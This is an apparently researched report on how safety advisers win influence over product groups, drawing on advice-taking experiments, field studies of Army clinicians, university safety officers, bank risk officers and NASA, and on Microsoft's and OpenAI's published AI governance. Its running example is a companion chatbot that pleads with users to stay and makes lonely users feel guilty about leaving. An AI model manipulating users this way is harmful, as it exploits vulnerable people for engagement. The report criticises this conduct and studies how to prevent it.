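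People who reported more power got slightly lower ratings, but the simple correlation was only −0.09 and not statistically significant. It became significant once the researchers controlled for gender, how long the colleagues had worked together and how good a leader the co-workers thought the person was. Co-workers' opinion of the person as a leader correlated much more strongly with the ratings, at 0.57. This may mean that good leaders listen, or that people who like a colleague give high marks for everything.

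To test whether power makes people discount advice, See and colleagues ran an experiment with 254 adults, who guessed the value of coins in photographs of jars. The participants then spent two minutes writing about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Next, they saw estimates attributed to another person, which were actually the correct answers to the nearest dollar. Those who wrote about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. Writing about having power also made people more confident in their first estimates, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

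In another experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees with advice from real students who were sometimes wrong. Those who remembered having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, while those who remembered lacking it gave it 0.25. The first group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average and the second group's by $8,748, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence that power makes people less accurate is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them listen less to advice.

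Tost and colleagues used a similar writing exercise in a coin-jar experiment with 132 students. Those who remembered having power gave advice a weight of 0.14, while those who remembered someone having power over them gave it a weight of 0.63. This gap is more than five times the one See and colleagues found. The powerful groups in the two experiments behaved much alike, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the powerless groups. The largest effects may therefore have more to do with how readily powerless people defer than with powerful people ignoring advice.

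Tost and colleagues also studied expertise by telling some of 199 participants that their adviser was among the top 5% of performers and others that the adviser was average. Participants who remembered lacking power ignored the expert on 7% of their judgements and the average adviser on 31%. Those who remembered having power ignored the expert on 56% of their judgements and the average adviser on 53%. These powerful participants also felt more competitive when the adviser was an expert. In a further experiment, encouraging powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their adviser led them to give an expert's advice more weight than a novice's.

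If managers respond in the same way, replacing a junior safety adviser with an eminent one will do little to persuade a product manager who feels powerful. Starting with a goal the adviser and manager share, such as a companion that parents do not complain about, might work better. But remembering power for two minutes is very different from having held it for years, and the one study of people's actual jobs found a weak relationship. None of the advisers in these experiments could block the judge's decision, so the results cannot show whether managers listen more carefully to an adviser whose approval they need.

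Schaerer, Tost and colleagues (2018), in *Advice Giving*, found that giving advice makes people feel more powerful and that people give it partly because they want to feel powerful. A manager who suspects a safety adviser of this motive may sometimes be right.

### Help that nobody asked for

A safety team often thinks of its work as help. In 1982 the psychologists Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna set out what is known as the threat-to-self-esteem model, a theory of why people can resent help. Help can show that someone cares, but it can also imply that the recipient is incompetent or dependent. When the second message is stronger, the recipient feels worse, thinks less of the helper and tries to manage alone.

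Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance concerns freedom more than competence. When people feel that someone is taking away a choice they believed was theirs, they want it back, and they often find the forbidden option more attractive. A manager who had no strong feelings about the companion's evening messages might start defending them once the safety team said they had to be removed.

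The two theories predict different reactions to the same arrangement. A mandatory review of every product does not single out any group as less competent, so it should do little harm to self-esteem, but it takes away a choice and could provoke reactance. When a single group is offered voluntary help because executives are worried about it, the group is free to refuse, but everyone can see that it is considered to be in trouble. Making the review optional could therefore remove resentment about losing a choice but leave resentment about being seen as less competent.

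Deelstra and colleagues (2003), in *Receiving instrumental support at work*, tested the self-esteem theory in an experiment with 48 temporary administrative workers. They looked at how imposed help affected the workers' feelings about themselves, their reactions to the interaction and their physiological responses. The reactions were generally negative, except when workers faced a problem they could not solve. In that case, imposed help had a neutral effect rather than a positive one.

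This is a small experiment, but surveys of people in ordinary jobs suggest something similar. In *When Helping Is Not Helping*, Spector describes a survey of 496 nurses in which those who received a lot of unhelpful help were more likely to feel overloaded, burned out and frustrated. Unhelpful help included unwanted advice, conflicting advice from different people, and impractical advice, such as a suggestion that broke the employer's rules. The survey cannot establish which came first, since an exhausted nurse may also find suggestions more irritating. In *The Right Support*, a thesis that includes a study of 99 full-time employees, the helper's perceived motives and whether the help felt disempowering both mattered to how people reacted.

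The best time to help the companion group may be after its engineers have tried and failed to stop the pleading. Before that, they would probably rather solve the problem themselves. Schein's process consultation, in which the client takes part in the diagnosis, might also make the help feel less imposed. But the safety team cannot always wait for the group to get stuck. A product group may not think it has a problem, whereas the workers in Deelstra and colleagues' experiment knew when they had one they could not solve.

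### From volunteers to product groups

The largest difference between the laboratory and a company is that volunteers give up nothing by following advice. Their only goal is accuracy, which sometimes earns them a bonus. A product manager may believe the adviser completely and still launch because the repairs would cost too much. Weight of advice measures only what people believe, so it cannot detect this kind of refusal.

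Companies also turn estimates into yes-or-no decisions. A company might, for example, delay any chatbot whose rate of harmful answers is 5% or more. The manager who moved from 2% to 4.4% listened to the adviser, but the launch would still go ahead. To reach 5%, he would need to give the advice a weight of at least 0.375. With the average weights that Bailey and colleagues found, he would end at about 5.8% if he thought the adviser was good and just under 5% if he had no opinion of the adviser, so a small difference in the adviser's reputation could decide whether the launch is delayed.

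An adviser who expects this may be tempted to exaggerate. If the manager always gives advice a weight of 0.3, an adviser who wants him to end at 10% has to claim a rate of nearly 29%. This might work once, but when the manager learns that the real figure was 10%, he has a good reason to give the next warning less weight, which gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate more.

Volunteers in most of the experiments never meet the adviser again, whereas the two sides in a company have a history. Yaniv and Kleinberger argued that people worry more about bad advice from an average adviser than they value the good advice, which would make a reputation slow to build. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) found that people learn whom to trust differently when they never find out the correct answer, and that their trust can become distorted when advisers tend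 to make the same mistakes as they do. A product group that rarely learns whether a warning was justified could therefore come to trust an adviser who misses the same problems it does.

Some differences between the laboratory and the workplace may make the safety team's job easier. Volunteers usually see only a number, but a product manager can question the adviser, read the transcripts and try the companion himself. If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasoning behind it, the laboratory average may understate the influence of a team that explains itself well. The adviser may also learn from the conversation that the manager was right.

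People may ignore advice even when the stakes are high. Overcoming Bias' *Ignoring Advice* quotes a study of 114 episodes of an Italian television game in which contestants played for large sums and could ask the audience to vote on what they should do. Their choices leaned towards the audience's advice, but the effect was not statistically significant. The audience had no special knowledge of the game, so contestants may have been sensible to ignore its advice.

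Finally, a launch decision often involves several people. Bailey and colleagues excluded 23 results because the judges were groups or pairs, so their average of 0.39 describes individuals deciding alone. A chatbot group could be more open to advice than its manager would be alone if one engineer already shares the safety team's worry and says so in the meeting. It could be less open because a manager who might have changed his mind in private would have to do so in front of the people who built the feature.

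## Field studies of safety and risk advisers in other industries

Several researchers have spent years watching specialists try to win over people who, unlike volunteers in a laboratory, can lose something by taking advice. An Army commander who follows a psychologist's advice may have to do without a soldier for a week, a scientist may lose an afternoon, and a banker may lose a profitable trade. Most of these studies compare a few groups inside one or two organisations. They show in detail how an adviser gains or loses influence, but the brigades or banks they compare can also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

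### Assigned to a unit, anchored in a clinic

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army opened outpatient mental health clinics for its brigades. A clinician could recommend that a soldier with post-traumatic stress skip a field exercise, but the soldier's commander decided whether to allow it. DiBenigno's (2016) doctoral dissertation, which became a journal article in 2018, compared four combat brigades at one Army post over 30 months. The wider project covered 18 clinics at four posts and included more than 600 hours of interviews and observation, according to MIT Sloan's *Can organizational change help the Army address PTSD?*

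Commanders had a practical reason to refuse. According to a Yale article reposted by NNED, an American behavioural-health network, they typically needed at least 90% of their sub-units ready for deployment, and the Army regularly assessed them on this. The clinicians cared about the individual patient. They thought of commanders as "bullies", while commanders thought of them as "Berkeley hippies". The two sides also disagreed about how much a commander should know about a soldier's health, and about whether soldiers should simply toughen up.

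Commanders followed the clinicians' recommendations 18% of the time in two of the brigades and 90% of the time in the other two. All four brigades had a clinic close by and the usual arrangements for getting groups to cooperate, so neither can explain the gap. The clinics with the 90% rate assigned each clinician to particular units, while commanders in the other two brigades had no regular clinician to deal with.

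DiBenigno calls the successful arrangement anchored personalisation. It works roughly like this:

1. The clinic makes one clinician the contact for a few units and sends that clinician their soldiers.
2. The clinician and the commanders deal with each other repeatedly, and the stereotypes weaken.
3. The clinician learns what the unit needs its soldiers for, while the commander learns what the treatment is meant to achieve.
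4. Together they find solutions that help the soldier recover and keep the unit ready.
5. The clinician still works among other clinicians, who make it harder to drift into the commander's way of thinking.

The last step distinguishes these clinicians from embedded advisers. Clinicians who worked fully inside a brigade also got to know its commanders, but the Yale Daily News reports that they were at high risk of losing sight of their own goals.

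The relationship between clinicians and commanders could affect how a soldier under 24-hour observation was treated. One soldier, in a brigade without assigned clinicians, had to sleep on a cot at the unit's front desk, which was humiliating and bad for his recovery, while a soldier in a brigade with them slept at a sergeant's house. Both commanders kept their soldier under observation, so counting accepted recommendations might not distinguish the two cases. An AI company that counts how many of its safety team's recommendations a product group accepts could miss the same kind of difference.

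Another possible explanation for the jump from 18% to 90% is that clinicians who knew a commander well stopped recommending things he was sure to refuse. In one case a clinician let a soldier attend a training exercise under closer supervision and in a less stressful role, when a clinician who didn't know the commander might have told the soldier to stay home. DiBenigno regards such solutions as good for both sides, and they may well have been. But acceptance rises both when managers listen more and when advisers ask for less, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed. There were also only two brigades in each group, so more sympathetic senior officers could explain part of the gap.

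Assigning clinicians to particular units also makes their time harder to use fully. A clinician who can see any soldier fills every appointment, while an assigned clinician can't cover for a colleague whose units need more care than usual. In an AI company, one safety specialist might have little to do while another handled two launches at once. DiBenigno argued that better care could outweigh this loss. The loss is easier to accept when the alternative is commanders ignoring four recommendations out of five.

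Under this arrangement, one specialist would handle the companion chatbot group's questions for a couple of years but sit with the safety team. The specialist would know that the group's manager has to report daily use every Friday. Safety colleagues who had never met the manager could ask why the latest compromise still let the chatbot plead with users.

### Before the first quarrel

Assignment gave clinicians a chance to build influence, but not all of them used it. A later study, *Rapid Relationality* (DiBenigno, 2020), reconstructed the histories of 56 commander–clinician pairs to find out why some clinicians regularly got cooperation. It added more Army posts that used the assigned arrangement, so this time organisational structure could not explain much of the difference.

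The timing of relationship-building mattered a great deal, because a clinician and a commander have only a short period of working together before they first clash. A clinician who builds a relationship in that period can draw on it when the first dispute comes. If the clinician waits, a major conflict or several small ones may settle the commander's opinion first. Nobody can predict when a dispute will come, so it is safest to start at once.

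DiBenigno suggested giving clinicians time to introduce themselves to commanders and learn about their work, so that their first conversation would not be about a soldier the commander wanted back. Clinicians with heavy patient loads and no time for this largely failed to gain influence. An AI company could easily create the same problem by judging its safety specialists on the number of launch reviews they complete, since an adviser who visited a product group when there was no launch to review would look unproductive.

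This seems to conflict with the experiment on temporary workers, in which unrequested help was received better when people could not solve a problem themselves. Both findings may hold if the adviser visits early but does not try to fix anything. The safety adviser could get to know the companion group's engineers and learn their plans in January, then offer help with the pleading in March, after they had failed to stop it themselves.

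Personal characteristics, such as gender, also affected how hard clinicians had to work to gain influence. Some had fewer tactics available or needed slower, more tiring ones to gain the same influence, and their opportunity could pass before they succeeded. If one safety adviser persuades people faster than another, a safety lead should therefore be careful about attributing the whole difference to skill.

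A commander who came to trust a clinician may remember their first meeting as better than it was, which would distort accounts of how the relationship developed. Commanders also have unusual control over their soldiers' lives, so the tactics clinicians used with them may be more than an adviser needs with a friendly product manager, or less than one needs with a powerful executive.

### Authority through chores

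Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared two safety groups at a large American research university that she calls Eastern. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. Both groups helped laboratories get internal licences, trained the scientists, and inspected the labs. Their qualifications and legal powers were similar, and 71 laboratories had to deal with both. Huising shadowed the two groups five days a week for four months, then returned several days a month over 22 months. She also conducted 61 interviews.

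The groups made different choices about menial work. The health physicists did everything themselves, including collecting waste, delivering supplies and cleaning up after accidents. They inspected labs with a Geiger counter at least every two weeks and took samples from floors and sinks. The biosafety officers kept the work that needed scientific or legal knowledge and left the rest to contractors, the facilities department and the labs. They normally visited labs once a year, by appointment, and spoke mainly to one designated person.

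Huising calls the chores scut work, a hospital term for jobs that less qualified staff could do. In her account, they mattered because they gave the health physicists a reason to be in the labs. Someone who collects waste every other week soon learns which lab is rushing to publish and which students slept through the safety training. The health physicists used this knowledge to make rules easier to follow, correct mistakes privately and understand people's complaints. In turn, the scientists became more willing to do what the health physicists asked. Huising calls this ability to get people to comply voluntarily relational authority.

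At one meeting, biologists spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire expensive outsiders to move their chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then took a few minutes to promise that his group would check, pack and move the radioactive materials and set up the new labs, provided the scientists stopped using the materials two days before the move. After the meeting, a faculty member and the department administrator thanked him, and the faculty member later welcomed and supported the safety work in his own lab. Another time, the health physicists lent a demanding professor their own laboratory, and in return he told them a good deal about how other departments worked.

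The health physicists also corrected people informally. When one found a contaminated needle in the wrong bin, a researcher complained that the training had been confusing. The health physicist listened, told the researchers to move the needles into the right container, left supplies and had the lab retrained within a week. The biosafety officers issued formal reprimands for similar mistakes after annual inspections. This angered the labs, which really were confused about which waste went into which container.

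The most telling comparison is how the two groups enforced the rule that laboratory doors stay closed. The rule irritated scientists who carried glassware in and out all day. One said that her group would have to close its doors about 40 times a day, and that opening them while holding chemicals was itself dangerous. The health physicists often heard this complaint. They agreed that the rule was annoying, repeated it, and looked in over the next few days to see whether anyone was obeying. They struggled with the same doors themselves when pushing carts.

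The biosafety officers did not know how much the rule requiring closed doors annoyed people until complaints had reached managers. When someone asked which regulation required this, the officers admitted that the rule was based on their professional judgement. The university dropped the rule and replaced the signs.

Managers were listening then because Eastern was setting up a new management system after an inspection by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Of 13 complaints about the biosafety officers' advice, 11 reached managers, compared with none of the seven about the health physicists. The managers made the biosafety officers write down their procedures and handed much of the oversight to academic departments. They also gave the disposal of biological needles and broken glass to the health physicists, who negotiated extra staff and money for it.

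This does not prove that the health physicists made the university safer. Huising measured complaints and control over work, and the two groups had similarly clean records before the new system arrived. One health physicist described the benefit of fixing a problem on the spot: "No one complains, there is no record". Unrecorded fixes help the adviser's relationship with the group being advised, but they may be bad for everyone else. If a safety adviser quietly fixes how a companion chatbot treats grieving users, another group building a language tutor may make the same mistake a month later.

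Advisers can also detect radioactivity with a Geiger counter while the scientist watches, an advantage Huising does not emphasize. Huising judges the known dangers of the two kinds of material to be roughly similar, but it must help to be able to show somebody that the container is contaminated.

In an AI company, the equivalent of collecting waste might be repairing the script that runs a product group's tests, or reading 500 tedious transcripts the week before a deadline. An adviser who did this would see the companion's draft personality long before anybody filled in a review form. But the adviser would also risk becoming what Peter Block called a pair of hands, welcome only for chores. The health physicists avoided this because they kept the right to tell people to stop. Other advisers may lack that right, and Huising notes that her results may also depend on scientists outranking the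 people who inspected them.

### Sharing expertise or guarding it

Biosafety officers who relied on expertise that outsiders could not follow lost much of their independence, but guarding knowledge can sometimes help. In *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?*, a qualitative study of 12 Italian hospitals, Radaelli, Currie and Mantere examined people such as quality managers, who work between a hospital's executives and its clinical professions. The study identified four combinations of tactics and two routes to lasting influence.

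A "selfless integrator" shares knowledge openly and connects groups, which makes it possible to move between parts of the organisation. A "selfish quasi-professional" keeps knowledge opaque and consults in a narrow field, which secures a durable specialist role. A safety adviser who taught the chatbot group to run its own tests would be following the integrator's route. An adviser who was the only person able to interpret the test for emotional dependency would be following the quasi-professional's route, and the group would keep inviting that adviser for as long as it needed the test.

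A company should care which of these routes an adviser takes, even if both suit the adviser. Shared knowledge remains when somebody resigns, and it lets a product group check its work without waiting for an expert. But a group that has learned only half of the method may conclude that it no longer needs advice. Radaelli and colleagues traced quality managers' influence and roles, but greater influence does not necessarily mean healthier patients.

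The difference between the Italian hospitals and Eastern may come from what senior managers wanted. Eastern's managers were trying to turn professional judgement into procedures that ordinary staff could follow, so they targeted knowledge that nobody else could see. Where executives have no such plan, being hard to replace is probably comfortable.

Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years and, in a 2015 study, described a middle course between sharing and guarding. They argued that influence depended on toolmaking, meaning adopting, adapting and using risk tools while building personal connections with decision-makers. Risk managers compete with other specialists for the attention of executives, who have plenty of reports to choose from. A useful tool can bring a risk manager's view of a problem into meetings that are not about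 risk.

A safety team could, for example, add a line to the companion group's daily dashboard, beside the figure for daily use, showing how often the chatbot argued with someone who was trying to leave. The team would have to decide how simple to make the line, because the manager may stop asking them what it means if anyone can read it, and may stop looking at it if only a specialist can explain it. Two banks are too few to settle how much explanation a tool should need. A tool can also change decisions while measuring the wrong risk.

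In their 2019 ethnography of safety professionals, Dave Provan, Drew Rae and Sidney Dekker distinguished "safety work", meaning activities done in the name of safety such as audits, forms and reports, from the "safety of work", meaning how likely the job is to hurt the people doing it. They worried that safety professionals can spend their days on safety work with little effect on the safety of work. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, seen from the safety professional's point of view.

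The distinction also complicates the lesson from the health physicists. They did plenty of routine work, but it took them to the place where an accident might happen. A safety adviser who spends the same hours formatting review documents learns almost nothing about the companion. An ethnography can show how paperwork crowds out time with the people at risk, but not how many injuries more of that time would have prevented.

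### When appointing an expert makes others less careful

A statistical study of American banks suggests that a more influential adviser is not necessarily good for safety, contrary to what all the studies above assume. Around the turn of the century, regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking, and many banks appointed a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the bank. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why those banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives then soared. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether borrowers repay their loans.

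Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), an article by a company that sells risk-management software, describes a study of derivatives use at the 157 largest US banks. According to the article, big banks with a chief risk officer were far more likely than those without one to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives. If the officers had just been too weak to matter, exposure should have been about the same in both groups.

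Dobbin and his co-authors offered two explanations, one of which concerns the experts' aims. According to a University of Toronto article on Pernell's research, risk managers had started to present themselves as able to increase profits and to promote riskier behaviour in the name of "maximizing risk-adjusted returns". By the time banks promoted them to chief risk officer, they were ready to see derivatives as the right tool.

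An invented example shows how an honest risk officer could give advice that leaves a bank more exposed in a crisis. Suppose a bank's loans earn $10 million a year and, given their estimated risk, the bank holds $100 million of capital against them, a return of 10%. A derivative that costs $2 million a year appears to halve the risk, so with it the bank would earn $8 million and need only $50 million of capital, a return of 16%. The risk officer recommends it, and the bank uses the other $50 million to double its lending. If the derivative then fails in a crisis, the bank has twice as many loans as before and the same capital to absorb the losses.

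The researchers' other explanation is that the appointment changed how everyone else behaved. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if they had earned it. The researchers suggested that organisations do something similar. Once a bank had a senior risk executive, its other managers could believe that someone was already dealing with risk, and had less reason to police themselves.

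A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter for a launch review. Suppose a chatbot group would catch 60 of every 100 serious faults without a safety team, and a new safety team catches half of the rest. If the group stays as careful as before, 20 faults reach users instead of 40. If it relaxes and catches only 20, the safety team receives 80 and misses 40, so users are no better off than before, even though the team can report that it stops 40 of every 100 faults. If the group relaxes any further, users are worse off than they were without the team.

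These numbers are invented, and the banking study cannot provide real ones for an AI company. The study also leaves cause and effect uncertain. Banks that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a chief risk officer first, and regulators may have pressed hardest on the banks that were already taking the most risk. Researchers can adjust for some differences between banks, but data on derivative holdings cannot show whether traders chose to be less careful because their bank had hired a chief risk officer.

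American law has since made a cleaner comparison possible. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* describes rules that require publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to also designate a chief risk officer. Banks just below and just above $50 billion are probably similar apart from the requirement. Comparing them would avoid the problem that some banks may choose to appoint risk officers because they take more risks. It might not show what happens when a company creates the job because its executives want a risk officer.

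A popular explanation for the financial crisis was that traders exploited weak controls and risk managers had no power to stop them. If that is right, a company should give its safety team more authority. But more authority could do harm if the risk managers themselves favoured the dangerous product. An AI company might guard against this by checking what its safety team gets credit for. A team praised mainly for helping products launch faster has an incentive similar to that of a risk officer rewarded for profits.

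### NASA and the case for independent money

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* supports the opposite worry, that specialists can be too weak and too dependent. A piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing during launch in January 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, concerned engineers wanted images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Sixteen days after launch, *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

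The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August. It examined NASA's organisation as well as the foam, and found that safety staff had been present at important discussions but were passive and had not served as a channel for the engineers' concerns. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that it was safe.

Much of the Board's explanation concerned funding and authority. Shuttle safety staff depended for funding on the programme they were supposed to check, and the safety office at NASA headquarters did not have direct authority over them. People in that position can feel pressure to stay quiet without being threatened, because they know who pays for next year's posts and which remarks will prolong a meeting.

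The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers, which gave permission to fly without meeting a requirement. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the whole shuttle safety organisation. In an AI company, the technical authority would correspond to an approver whose budget the product group does not control.

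Investigators writing an accident report can obtain emails and records that a company would never show an ethnographer, and they can establish who knew what on a particular day. But they investigate only after a disaster. No board examined the flights on which dependent safety staff spoke up and managers listened, so the report cannot be used to estimate how often the old arrangement worked.

The shuttle's later record also doesn't prove that the reforms succeeded. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. It had lost two crews in the 113 missions through *Columbia*'s last, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights without any reforms would have been about two in three.

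Independent funding alone would not have made NASA's safety staff notice the danger. The people most worried about the wing were engineers who understood it. The laboratory study shows that advisers can work closely with the people they advise without being paid directly by them. At Eastern, academic departments transferred money to the university administration, which employed both safety groups, so an annoyed scientist was not paying the inspector directly. The health physicists, who were funded this way, still visited every two weeks.

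### Which conditions AI companies share

The Army's basic problem seems similar to the one in the chatbot example. A commander is responsible for readiness and a product manager for daily use, while the adviser is responsible for people who may be harmed in the pursuit of those goals. Each adviser will also need the same commander's or manager's cooperation again. Either organisation can sincerely value both health and performance, yet measure its managers on only one of them.

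Commanders and clinicians could often find a solution that helped both sides, because a soldier who recovers is useful to the unit. By contrast, an AI companion that makes lonely people feel guilty about leaving may raise daily use precisely because it harms them. If the same message causes both the extra use and the harm, friendly contact between safety advisers and the product group won't produce a version that keeps the use without the harm. Someone then has to accept lower daily use, which may require a rule or an executive's decision.

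Anchoring also depends on the adviser having a profession or a group of colleagues to be anchored in. Army clinicians worked among colleagues who shared their profession. The health physicists at Eastern held, or were working towards, a professional accreditation that required at least six years of responsible experience. AI safety specialists come from many fields and have no comparable licence. A large central team may supply some of the same support. At a start-up with two safety specialists, an adviser assigned to a product group could easily go weeks without hearing a colleague disagree with the group's manager.

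Huising points out that scientists at Eastern did not want to take over radiation safety. But AI engineers may see designing safety tests as their own job, as Abbott's theory would predict. If the safety team does chores for them, this could build trust, as it did in the labs, or it could confirm their view that the team is there to run errands.

The university could also lose access to materials its scientists needed if it broke the rules, so its safety groups could offer advice that kept the research going. An American company generally needs no licence to release a chatbot companion, so its safety team must often rely on executives' fear of a scandal. A bank's chief risk officer has a regulator's backing, but the derivatives study shows that satisfying regulators does not necessarily reduce risk.

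AI products are easier to change than a shuttle in orbit. A company can release an AI companion to 1% of users, watch what happens and withdraw it the same afternoon, so it can rely less on approval before launch than NASA did. But frequent changes also create work that NASA's safety staff did not have. The companion's personality may change every fortnight, long after the safety team has approved it, so the findings of an adviser who visits once a year will soon be out of date.

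## How AI companies describe their own arrangements

NASA's safety arrangements became public because a shuttle broke apart and investigators could demand the records. AI companies mostly describe their own arrangements, in transparency reports, safety frameworks and blog posts. These documents show that a company has made a public commitment and has worked out a procedure, at least to the point of writing down who sends what to whom. Both help a safety adviser, who can quote the commitment to a reluctant manager.

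A document like this can't prove that advice changes products. A company could publish the same procedure whether its executives overrule half the warnings they receive or none. If Meyer and Rowan were right about decoupling, we should also expect a polished procedure from an organisation that does its real work some other way. The wording therefore deserves close attention, because a team that "approves" launches has a different job from one that "provides guidance" on them, and companies don't always distinguish the two carefully.

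### Microsoft

Microsoft has a hub-and-spoke design, with its Office of Responsible AI as the hub and an executive council on top. The council, as Microsoft describes it, meets quarterly under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every area of the business, including engineering and sales. Division leaders put new policies into practice, and champions in the product groups help with the daily work. The people who run the programme also speak regularly to a committee of the board of directors.

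The vice presidents on the council represent business areas whose products need review, so line managers help oversee the staff specialists. This could work well, since a vice president who has heard the debate over a rule may enforce it more willingly in their own area. It could also make members lenient with one another, because each will soon have a launch of their own.

A new feature takes roughly this path:

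1. The product group's answers to the company's short questionnaire determine its requirements. New quality controls are meant to catch features that end up with the wrong ones.
2. The group assesses the risks of its own feature. Central teams do further testing where the technology or its use could have a large impact.
3. If the feature counts as a sensitive use, the group has to notify the Office of Responsible AI, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing published by the OECD. Besides the risk of injury, the criteria cover threats to human rights and serious effects on a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare.
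4. A centrally managed review before release checks that the group has dealt with the risks.
5. After release, incidents and user reports feed into later versions of the rules.

In 2025 the office started a programme that gives teams early advice on capabilities that no rule yet covers, such as AI systems that remember their users or operate a computer for them. This comes closest to the early conversation that could have saved the chatbot group its five-week repair. For other products, contact is mandatory. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes reviews of every flagship model that the company added to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models.

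At Microsoft, the companion chatbot would fall under a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which applies to open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation across sessions. The policy requires techniques to prevent anthropomorphic behaviour (acting like a person), sets boundaries to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled, and adds safeguards for young people. An adviser and a manager there would argue about what the rule covers rather than whether pleading is a problem. A companion that begs a user to stay clearly acts like a person, but so does one that remembers the name of the user's dog, and early testers loved the warmth. The group would still need someone to judge how strictly to read the rule, because that decision could end the product or leave it unchanged.

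More than 80 employees from over 30 teams, including some in product development, helped rewrite the Responsible AI Standard, the company-wide rules that include this policy. If Schein was right about shared diagnosis, people who helped write a rule should resist it less. But these employees are a tiny share of those who have to follow the Standard, and the companion's manager probably did not take part.

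It is harder to tell how much authority the central experts have over a launch. Microsoft writes that the sensitive-uses programme "provides oversight" and that the office works with product teams "to provide guidance". The 2025 report called the same work "hands-on counseling". Counselling is advice, but oversight could mean review or approval. The check before release sounds more like approval, but a reviewer who verifies that the group has dealt with a risk could be testing the feature or confirming that a form is complete. It is unclear from these phrases who signs off on a launch, or who could overrule a reviewer who refused to sign.

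The published counts are also hard to interpret. Microsoft variously describes its yearly figure of nearly 2,500 generative AI cases as pre-release reviews it conducted, cases employees submitted for guidance, and releases it assessed. The wording is probably just loose, but a count of submissions can include features that never shipped, while a count of releases leaves out every feature that a reviewer stopped. Either way, the figure comes to about ten cases per working day, which is manageable with many reviewers, or with a few who spend little time on each case.

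The sensitive-uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 of them came in the latest year, roughly twice the earlier yearly average. Product groups may be building riskier things, or they may have become better at recognising when to ask. Nearly 30% of the latest cases were solutions built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those concerned healthcare and the life sciences. In such cases the product team may already have a client waiting, so a refusal would also disappoint someone outside the company.

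Microsoft does seem to refuse some projects. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's 2023 claim that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. But Microsoft publishes counts of its reviews without a count of refusals, so readers can't tell whether refusals are rare or routine. Its case studies don't help either. In the one on its image generators, the development teams identified violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks, the company built in protection at several layers, and both models launched. A case in which the reviewers and the builders disagreed would be more useful, though a company would understandably prefer not to publish one.

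### OpenAI

OpenAI designed its formal process for safety advice to address much larger dangers than a chatbot that acts too attached to its users. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

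OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from several functions, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's announcement of the framework lists what the group can recommend, from approving a release to requesting more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

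In the terms used for the companion example, the SAG is a reviewer and the chief executive is the approver. The SAG itself approves only the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. This gives it the power to define the problem, as in Abbott's account of professions, because the threat model determines which dangers OpenAI tests for. An executive can reject the SAG's view of the safeguards, but would still be working from the SAG's account of the danger.

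The framework also limits the executive a little. OpenAI has promised not to release a model with High capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so an executive who releases one against the SAG's advice has to maintain that the safeguards meet that standard. But the same executive decides what is sufficient, so the promise requires leadership only to have a reason for overriding the advice.

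OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. An agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 gives the committee explicit authority to halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is one of OpenAI's firmest commitments, because quietly dropping such an agreement would be harder than editing a page on the company's website.

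It is unclear whether the committee would use its veto. Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar, told him it was hard to know how well a company is run because companies don't have to publish much. Like the part-time directors in Schuett's account, the committee depends on executives to tell it about a problem in time.

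None of this would help with the companion. Emotional dependency in lonely users is a real harm, but it falls well short of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many smaller risks, so someone presumably advises its chatbot designers. The framework describes a dispute over a whole model's most dangerous abilities, which may reach the chief executive a few times a year, so a product manager's argument about a goodbye message would go through some other process.

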